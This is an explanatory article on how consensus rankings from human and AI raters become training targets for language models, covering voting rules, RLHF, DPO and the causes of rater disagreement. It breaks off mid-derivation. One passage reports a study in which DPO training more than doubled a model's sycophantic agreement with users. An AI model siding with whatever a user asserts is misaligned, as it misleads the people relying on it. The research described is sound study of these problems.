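# Consensus rankings as training targets for AI alignment: what they estimate, how robust they are and what they leave out

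## What a consensus ranking is and where model training uses one

A consensus ranking is a single order of several items, computed from the rankings of many people who do not entirely agree. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a rule for computing one in the eighteenth century, and social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, took its modern form in the 1950s with Kenneth Arrow's work on their limits. Developers of language models now also need to combine people's rankings. The items are a model's responses to a prompt, and the developers train the model to produce more responses like those ranked near the top. A consensus ranking used this way is a target order.

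OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chat assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes how volunteers read several replies to the same prompt and dragged them into order of preference. The project was configured to collect three independent rankings of each set of replies. Suppose two volunteers ranked three replies A, B, C and the third ranked them B, A, C. The project needed to combine these rankings into one order because it planned to train a model on the result.

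### Rankings, win shares and distance

A rater is a person or an AI judge that compares or ranks responses. A ranking orders all the responses, while a pairwise comparison records only which of two the rater prefers. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so three responses give three comparisons and nine give 36.

Pooling all raters' comparisons gives each pair of responses a win share, the fraction of raters who prefer one response to the other. In the example, A's win share against B is two thirds, and A and B each have a win share of 1 against C. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that most of the methods they cover take win shares as their only input. Training with these methods therefore uses no other information from the rankings, such as which raters share a whole set of preferences.

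Kendall tau distance measures how far apart two rankings are: it is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. The volunteers' two rankings differ only on A and B, so their distance is 1. The largest possible distance between rankings of three items is 3, for an order and its exact reverse. With so few items it is easy to measure every possible order against all three volunteers:

| Order | Distance to A, B, C (two raters) | Distance to B, A, C (one rater) | Total over the three raters |
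|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The order A, B, C has the smallest total, so it is the Kemeny ranking. OpenAssistant used a different voting rule, ranked pairs, which gives the same ranking here.

Voting rules do not always agree like this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules produce three different orders, each with a different option in first place. Narrow majorities prefer A to B (12 of 23) and B to C (13 of 23), but 15 voters prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The orders differ because the rules weigh the same rankings differently.

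Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs with four human judgments each, and found such disagreement in about 39% of them, even after setting aside pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learnt to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then collect comparisons of the model's responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

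Raters supply comparisons and the network has to supply scores, so something must connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend on the gap between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. With a gap of 1, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored response is about 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to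 the rater's choice.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would carry the language model towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

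where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known fact about the objective above: its best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this says that a response's score equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only gaps between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the language model's own probabilities and the starting model's:

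$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring network or reinforcement learning.

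In either method, small differences in score can produce large differences in behaviour. A two-to-one split among raters corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best solution multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the favoured response over the other by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that an aggregation error that looks minor in the scores can become a major one in the finished model.

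According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams seldom run through these stages just once; they keep revising the preference data and the reward models. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons are still the basic signal across the variants of preference training.

At some point, developers have to combine the raters' conflicting judgments into one ranking. They can merge the labels before training, train on the conflicting labels so that minimizing the loss produces a compromise, or combine an AI judge's comparisons of new responses during reinforcement learning. Many pipelines use more than one of these methods.

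### Merging labels before training

OpenAssistant merged whole rankings, but most datasets contain only pairs, so they merge judgments one pair at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, had three to five people rate each pair on a scale of preference strength. It kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise, it averaged the three and rounded the result to a whole number.

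The same votes can produce different results depending on the details of such a procedure. Suppose the three volunteers from the OpenAssistant example have only slight preferences between A and B, so two give A one point and the other gives B one point. The average is a third of a point in A's favour, which rounds to zero, and the dataset records a tie. A majority vote on the same judgments would record a win for A. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority label and treat the rest as noise. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, also averages raters' votes but does not round, so its judge model would learn to predict a third of a point in A's favour.

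Rankings from AI judges also need to be merged. *RewardAnything* (2025) has several language models rank the same responses, then looks for the longest sequence that at least a chosen number of them agree on. If two of the three volunteers must agree, this method turns their rankings into A, B, C. If all three must agree, it can keep only two replies, either A above C or B above C.

Some developers avoid disagreement between judges by using one judge or none. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes DPO training on pairs built to have a clear gap in quality. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these pairs label a larger model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected, with no judge involved, and a GPT model judged another 125,000. Each pair gets a single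 label this way, but the source of the labels can still be harmful. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, siding with whatever the user asserts) more than doubled during DPO, and that training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the size-based pairs alone.

### Pooling conflicting labels inside the loss

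InstructGPT, the best-known early system, mostly did not merge rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. Raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. About 40 contractors did the labelling. To gather comparisons quickly, OpenAI asked a contractor to rank between four and nine responses to one prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

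Comparisons from the same ranking closely resemble each other, so when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team then processed all the comparisons from a prompt together and divided their loss by the number of pairs. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the network had to read each response only once. Dividing the loss also gave every ranking equal weight, so each of the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses counts a sixth as much as each of the six from a ranking of four.

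To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so there was usually no second label to merge with the first. When contractors judged the same material, they agreed about 73% of the time. Their disagreements were spread across thousands of prompts, and the reward model had to fit one scoring function to all the labels.

If two raters prefer response A, one prefers response B, and all three labels go into the training data, no scores can fit every label perfectly. The total loss is smallest when the predicted chance of preferring A is two thirds, which is A's win share. DPO behaves in the same way, but its scores come from the language model's own probabilities. With many responses, the loss must reconcile many win shares at once, and under ideal conditions the resulting order is the one Borda's rule would give. Conitzer and colleagues call this kind of pooling "rather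 intransparent", which seems fair because a developer can run the whole procedure without noticing that it contains a voting rule.

### Turning fresh comparisons into rewards

Newer pipelines also rank responses while the language model is being trained. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version in unusual detail. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and an AI judge compares them two at a time. The judge was trained partly on the HelpSteer3 collection, so its verdicts depend in part on human labels that had already been merged once.

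Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments per prompt, which NVIDIA considered too many. It instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with its two neighbours, for 16 judgments in all. In each comparison, the judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking score breaks the tie. For example, if two responses both score 4 and the ranking score is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. That gap of 3 points is wider than the 1-point gap they would have if the judge had scored them 4 and 3. A response's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

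NVIDIA found that the model's hidden reasoning grew longer during training, so it adjusted the reward to favour shorter responses within each group. With the published settings, this adjustment alone can raise the shortest response by a full point relative to the longest, and there is a further bonus for brevity among the best-scoring responses. The target order in this pipeline therefore combines the judge's ranking with the developers' preference for shorter responses.

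Other teams use the full set of comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, has the judge compare all pairs of responses to each prompt, and PrivacyAlign does the same with its trained judge. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a simpler scheme as a baseline, which rewards each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Comparing pairs can add a lot of training time even when groups are small. In the experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a judge that compares pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scores each response separately.

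Judges' rankings also determine which data goes into earlier training stages. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a judge model picked the best of several candidate answers to each chat prompt, and the winners became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Only the top answer is used, so errors in ranking the others don't affect the training data.

Many coding and mathematics problems don't need a consensus ranking, because a program can check the answer. Consensus rankings matter for prompts where people can reasonably want different things from an answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning that mixes both kinds of task and sends each response to either a checking program or a reward model.

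Anyone building a target order must first decide what it should estimate, then choose an aggregation rule, find enough suitable raters, and limit the damage from careless or strategic ones. They then train the model on that order, and the loss function may alter it again. After training, they check for majority cycles, lost strength of preference, and minorities whose views the single order leaves out.

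## Deciding what the consensus is meant to estimate

When two raters prefer response A and a third prefers B, the third rater may have made a mistake or may want different qualities in an answer. Merging the labels produces A in both cases. Developers can safely outvote a mistake, but if they outvote a preference, they are choosing whose wishes the model will follow.

### Two readings of the same votes

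*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) contrasts two views of voting. One is that some candidates really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. The other is that voters want different things, and voting is a way to find a good compromise.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the first view in the eighteenth century. His model assumes that there is a true order and that a voter ranks any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. The best estimate is the order that makes the actual votes most probable, and Peyton Young showed two centuries later that this is the Kemeny ranking. On this view, a consensus is correct if it matches the true order, and more raters bring it closer. If each rater judges a pair correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three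 is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

On the second reading, the consensus summarises a population's preferences, as a median summarises a set of numbers, and there is no true order for it to match. The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, the number with the smallest total distance to all three. Similarly, the Kemeny ranking is the order with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. The summary is correct if it describes the right population and uses a criterion that suits its purpose. If the population is split 60–40, adding raters measures the split more precisely but does not reduce the disagreement.

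Since Kemeny's rule fits both readings, developers can't tell which one they have adopted by looking at their voting rule.

Much of machine learning shares Condorcet's view. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 method that estimates each rater's reliability to recover a single correct label. It adds that standard RLHF implicitly treats people's mixed feedback as a noisy estimate of one true preference. Researchers who study disagreement often lean toward the opposite view. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the opposing views can't all hold. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum from objective to subjective and recommends identifying where a task falls before deciding how to handle disagreement.

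Halpern and colleagues criticise reward modelling for treating raters as interchangeable and their differences in values as noise, though they grant that it has worked well where raters largely agree. The criticism applies best to majority labels, which erase the split between raters before training begins. Training on every label is more neutral in principle, because for a single pair it preserves the share of labels each response won, whether the dissenting labels are mistakes or preferences. Merged labels do seem to produce overconfident reward models. *Diverging Preferences* trained a reward model on merged helpfulness scores and found that it scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart where raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart where they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

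### A test using repeated judgments

Developers can get evidence about which reading fits by asking raters to judge some pairs twice. Suppose raters repeat their own choice 90% of the time. Suppose also that each rater has a settled preference on every pair and reports it wrongly with probability $e$, independently each time. A rater gives the same answer twice by reporting correctly both times or wrongly both times:

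$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.9$$

This gives an error rate of about 5%.

Now take two different raters. If they share one truth, their two labels are like two labels from the same person, so they should also agree 90% of the time. Suppose they agree only 70% of the time. The simplest way to account for the missing 20 points is a model of two opposed camps, in which a share $q$ of raters holds the minority preference. Two raters come from opposite camps with probability $2q(1-q)$, and they then agree only when exactly one of them makes an error, which happens 10% of the time. Agreement therefore falls by 80 points for such pairs of raters:

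$$0.9 - 0.8 \times 2q(1-q) = 0.7$$

The solution puts the minority at about 15%.

Without the repeats, a much simpler story would fit equally well. Raters who all shared one truth but made errors 18% of the time would produce the same votes:

| | One truth, 18% error | Two camps, 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Win share of the favoured response | 82% | 82% |
| Two raters agree | 70% | 70% |
| A rater repeats their own choice | 70% | 90% |

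By the same arithmetic, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is what a 16% error rate would produce with no conflict at all.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, a rater's leaning is their average vote over many repeats. The rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which raters disagree with themselves, is half the variance of the leanings. In the example the gap is 20 points, so the variance is 0.4. A variance of 0 means that all raters have the same leaning, and 1 means that half always vote for A and half always vote for B.

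Saravanan and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover this variance from one anonymous forced choice per rater, however many raters take part. An even split could come from two confident camps, from raters who answer erratically, or from raters who think the responses equally good but have to pick one. Asking each rater the same question more than once identifies the camps, and letting raters abstain identifies those who are indifferent. They checked their results only on synthetic data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without information about who gave which label, a broad class of statistical estimators cannot reliably measure how much raters' preferences vary.

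Real preference datasets seldom include repeated judgments of the same pair by the same person. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memories of them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

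If every mismatch was a reversal, a 68% match rate implies an error rate of 20%. Some mismatches may have been changes to "about the same", which the formula doesn't cover. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so there is no between-rater figure to compare. But the result suggests that raters might agree only about 70% of the time even if their views don't conflict.

### What breaks the test

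The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A rater who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it even if it was a mistake, and the test will then count error as conflict. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's judgment may change with working conditions, so fatigue could have a similar effect within one session. Delaying the second rating and swapping the order of the responses both help.

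*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, yet the correlation between different raters' overall ratings was only 0.47. The raters seem to differ from one another in stable ways, although the two figures are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

Different raters can also make the same mistake. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read and found that they tend to skip the later part of a response, especially if they go on to reject it. If a response has a false claim in its last paragraph, most raters might miss it, and miss it again if they rated the response a second time. They would then agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, but the consensus would be wrong. Independent errors matter if the consensus is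 meant to estimate the truth, because Conitzer and Sandholm show that without independence, any voting rule can be the best way to estimate the truth under some model of error.

If raters have unequal error rates, the two-camp model can estimate a minority that doesn't exist. Suppose the same answers are correct for everyone, but half the raters never err and the other half guess. On average, raters repeat their own answers 75% of the time, and two different raters agree 62.5% of the time. From those figures, the model estimates a minority of 15%. Checking each rater's own repeat rate would show which ones are guessing.

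Even if the 15% is real, it may not be a fixed group of people. Raters who agree in principle on half of the pairs and split evenly on the other half would produce the same 90% and 70%. Developers who want to know which pairs are contested need enough repeats to run the test separately on different types of prompt.

More fundamentally, some raters have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common the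 problem is.

Errors may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the lower scores are errors, averaging won't cancel them. But some of the pattern could come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

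Finally, a stable difference between raters may not reflect a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will give the same ratings when asked again, so the test will show a conflict, though clearer instructions might remove it.

### Why concordance is not enough

Most projects report a single measure of agreement instead of collecting repeats. For full rankings the classic one is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1939. It starts by adding up the ranks that each response received. Raters who agree produce totals that are far apart, and raters who don't produce totals that are close together. For $m$ raters and $K$ responses,

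$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(K^3 - K)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each total and the average total. Identical rankings give 1, and equal totals give 0. For the three volunteers who ranked A, B, C twice and B, A, C once, the totals are 4, 5 and 9 and the average is 6. That makes $S$ equal to 14 and $W$ about 0.78.

Low concordance can result from either error or conflict. If six raters rank three responses at random and happen to produce each of the six possible orders once, every response's ranks sum to 12 and $W$ is 0. The same happens if three raters firmly hold A, B, C and three firmly hold C, B, A. In both cases, each response also wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. Asking the raters to rank the responses again would separate the two groups, because the camps would repeat their orders and the guessers would mostly produce new ones.

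Other common measures of agreement also can't show why disagreement remains, even when they correct for chance. Kappa, the usual choice for pairwise labels, measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With two options and a chance rate of 50%, agreement of 71.4% gives a kappa of about 0.43. Correcting for chance is useful because two judges that each call a random 95% of responses safe will agree about 90% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement between AI judges can be misleading for this reason.

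### Why raters of model outputs disagree

*Diverging Preferences* was an early attempt, in 2024, to find out why raters disagree. Its team read 100 contested pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and developed a list of ten causes. Three team members then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes. Length was the most frequent, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Unclear prompts were a cause in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%.

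The team concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' errors. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses, and no rater judged a pair twice. Their "errors" category (14% and 24%) covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, so it doesn't measure how often raters made mistakes. Research from 2025 and 2026 looks more closely at particular kinds of task, and the causes of disagreement differ between them.

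#### Factual tasks

Condorcet's reading is most natural when a question has a correct answer, but experts disagree on such questions too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether medical answers met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in overall leniency explained little of the variation in verdicts, since physician identity accounted for 2.4% of it.

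Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Better prompts should therefore remove some of the disagreement, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

No physician judged the same case twice, so error can't be separated from real differences of opinion in the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas cite pathology studies that suggest error may play a large role. When pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Pathologists this inconsistent would often disagree with each other even if they all applied the same standards.

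Agreement tends to be higher on factual topics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

A model that always chose the majority's side would match an individual expert about 86% of the time, because the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the others. The paper is therefore too pessimistic in treating the experts' overall agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels.

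#### Style

Disagreement about style often comes from how people weigh different qualities. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven raters to compare models' writing overall and on separate qualities. Some favoured narrative clarity and others emotional immediacy. Six raters' overall choices matched their choices on at least one quality fairly closely, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random answers wouldn't produce. A ranking built from their votes therefore reflects how many of them favoured each quality.

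#### Safety

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to mental health prompts on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Reliability was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Disagreement was greater for responses on suicidal thoughts than for responses on ADHD.

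Interviews explained some of the gaps. One factor was how clearly each psychiatrist expected the model to state its limits. One gave high marks only if the model said it was an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of responses at 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

Carelessness does not easily explain such a consistent pattern. A rule about disclaimers in the instructions would probably have raised agreement, but only by deciding the question for the psychiatrists. Converting the scores to rankings would also hide some of the disagreement. Two psychiatrists who give the same response a 4 and a 2 have different standards, but they may still rank the responses in the same order, and one who gives nearly every response a 2 hardly ranks them at all.

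AI judges show a similar pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that they were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, and concluded that they don't share a definition of safety. Adding judges changes the mix of definitions, and the differences won't average out as independent errors would.

#### Values

Some questions have several acceptable answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, they asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 locally relevant prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, and a single-winner rule would have discarded all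 but one of them.

That percentage is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted about 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some rested on coherent local or cultural grounds. The study also shows that a forced choice can hide the fact that a participant finds several answers acceptable, since many of these participants would have had to rank one acceptable answer below another.

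Some disagreements are sharper. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate the cultural appropriateness of model responses from 1 to 5, and each of the 50 most contested responses received both a 1 and a 5. Rating times showed no sign of carelessness. These were the most extreme cases in the dataset, so they don't show how common such splits are. Asking the same people to rate the 50 responses again would show how many of the opposing ratings they stand by.

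## Choosing between Kemeny, Borda and a Mallows fit

The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all produce the same order from the rankings of OpenAssistant's three volunteers. With just five raters, though, the rules can disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green.

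The same votes could come from raters ranking three responses to a prompt. Suppose R is a detailed answer, G is a copy of R with a mistake added, and B is a short answer. All five raters prefer R to G. Two of them like detail and rank B last, and the other three like brevity and rank B first.

### The rules on five raters

All the rules can work from the pairwise votes. R beats G by 5 to 0, and B beats both R and G by 3 to 2.

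Borda's rule gives a response one point for every response that a rater places below it. R earns two points from each of the two raters who put it first and one point from each of the three who put it second, which makes 7. B earns 6 and G earns 2, so the Borda order is R, B, G. Dividing these counts by the number of raters and by the number of other responses gives the Borda scores, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. If $p_{ij}$ is the win share of response $i$ against response $j$ and there are $K$ responses, the Borda score is

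$$b(i) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority, which is the number of terms in that sum above one half. B has a Copeland score of 2, R has 1 and G has 0, so the order is B, R, G. Conitzer and Sandholm also subtract a point for each defeat, which gives the same order if no pair is tied. Either way, a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win.

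Kemeny's rule picks the order $c$ with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the raters' rankings $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$:

$$\min_c \sum_{v=1}^{n} d(\sigma_v, c)$$

With three responses there are only six orders to try. The last column of this table will be useful for understanding Borda's rule.

| Order | Total Kendall tau distance | Total squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| B, R, G | 4 | 12 |
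| R, B, G | 5 | 10 |
| R, G, B | 6 | 18 |
| B, G, R | 9 | 22 |
| G, B, R | 10 | 30 |
| G, R, B | 11 | 28 |

The Kemeny ranking is B, R, G, at a total distance of 4. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives a second way to compute an order's total, which is to take the lowest conceivable total and add the margin of each majority the order goes against. Following the majority on every pair overrules as few raters as possible: none on R and G, two on R and B, and two on G and B. The lowest conceivable total is therefore 4. R, B, G goes against the 3–2 majority for B over R, a margin of one vote, so its total is 5.

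### Why Borda puts R first

B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both other responses by majority, but Borda's rule ranks it second, behind R. The two raters who prefer R to B rank G in between, so each gives R a two-point lead over B. The three who prefer B to R rank them next to each other, so each gives B a one-point lead. These leads add up to four points for R and three for B, so R finishes one point ahead.

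In this example, the two raters put G between R and B only because it is a worse copy of R. Without G, the same five people would have chosen B over R by 3 to 2 under every rule. In the 1780s, Condorcet complained that Borda's method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" (quoted in Young 1994, *Optimal Group Decisions*). The extra point could be a merit of Borda's rule if the two raters had instead put G in between because they disliked B intensely, since it would then record a strength of preference that majority counts ignore.

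The objection matters in practice for model training because the responses to a prompt usually come from one model, and some may be near-copies of each other. A response can gain Borda points relative to its rivals just because the model also produced a slightly worse version of it.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) notes that, leaving ties aside, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny give the same order under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that whenever majorities prefer $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, the win share of $i$ over $k$ is at least as large as each of the other two. The five raters' rankings don't meet it. B has a win share of 60% over R, and R has 100% over G, so B would need 100% over G but has only 60%.

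Borda's rule also minimises a distance, though a different one from Kemeny's. Write $r_v(i)$ for the rank that rater $v$ gives response $i$, and $\bar r(i)$ for its average rank. If the consensus gives it rank $r(i)$, the total squared difference over $n$ raters is

$$\sum_i \sum_v \big(r(i) - r_v(i)\big)^2 = n\sum_i r(i)^2 - 2n \sum_i r(i)\,\bar r(i) + \text{constant}$$

Every order uses each rank from 1 to $K$ once, so the first sum is the same for every order and only the second sum matters. The second sum is largest in the Borda order, which gives rank 1 to the response with the lowest average rank, rank 2 to the next lowest and so on. The average ranks here are 1.6 for R, 1.8 for B and 2.6 for G, so the Borda order is R, B, G, which has the smallest squared total in the table.

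Squaring penalizes large moves more heavily. Going from R, G, B to B, R, G moves B two places, for a penalty of four, and moves R and G one place each, for a penalty of one each. Borda therefore gives R, B, G, which no rater submitted but which is only one swap away from both groups' orders. Kemeny returns the larger group's order. A developer who thinks the raters have different preferences might reasonably prefer Borda's compromise, as long as the set of responses doesn't contain many near-copies.

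### Kemeny as the centre of a Mallows model

A Mallows model describes a population of raters with a central ranking $c$ and a dispersion parameter $\phi$ between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater submits the ranking $\sigma$ is

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma, c)}}{Z(\phi)}$$

where $d$ is Kendall tau distance and $Z(\phi)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\phi$ is 0.5, each further pair out of order halves the probability. Near 0 almost everyone submits the central ranking, and at 1 all rankings are equally common.

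This is Condorcet's model in another form. Suppose a rater orders each pair correctly with probability $p$, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Each mistake replaces a factor of $p$ with a factor of $1-p$, so $\phi$ equals $(1-p)/p$.

Young's result now takes only a few lines. If the raters are independent, the probability of all their rankings together is the product of the individual probabilities:

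$$\prod_{v=1}^{n} P(\sigma_v) = \frac{\phi^{\,\sum_v d(\sigma_v,\, c)}}{Z(\phi)^n}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the central ranking, because every ranking has the same number of other rankings at each distance from it. Since $\phi$ is less than 1, the numerator is largest when the total distance in the exponent is smallest. The most likely central ranking is therefore the Kemeny ranking, whatever the value of $\phi$.

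The derivation extends to raters of unequal accuracy. Young gives a rater who is right with probability $p$ a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, so someone who is right 90% of the time counts about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. The less accurate rater still gets some weight because independent judgments that are right more than half the time carry information.

So a Mallows fit always gives the same order as Kemeny. It also estimates $\phi$, which lets developers predict how common each ranking should be and compare that prediction with the rankings they collected.

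### Checking the fit

The best estimate of $\phi$ makes the model's average distance from the centre equal to the observed average. The five raters are at a total distance of 4 from B, R, G, an average of 0.8. For three responses the equation is

$$\frac{\phi}{1+\phi} + \frac{\phi + 2\phi^2}{1+\phi+\phi^2} = 0.8$$

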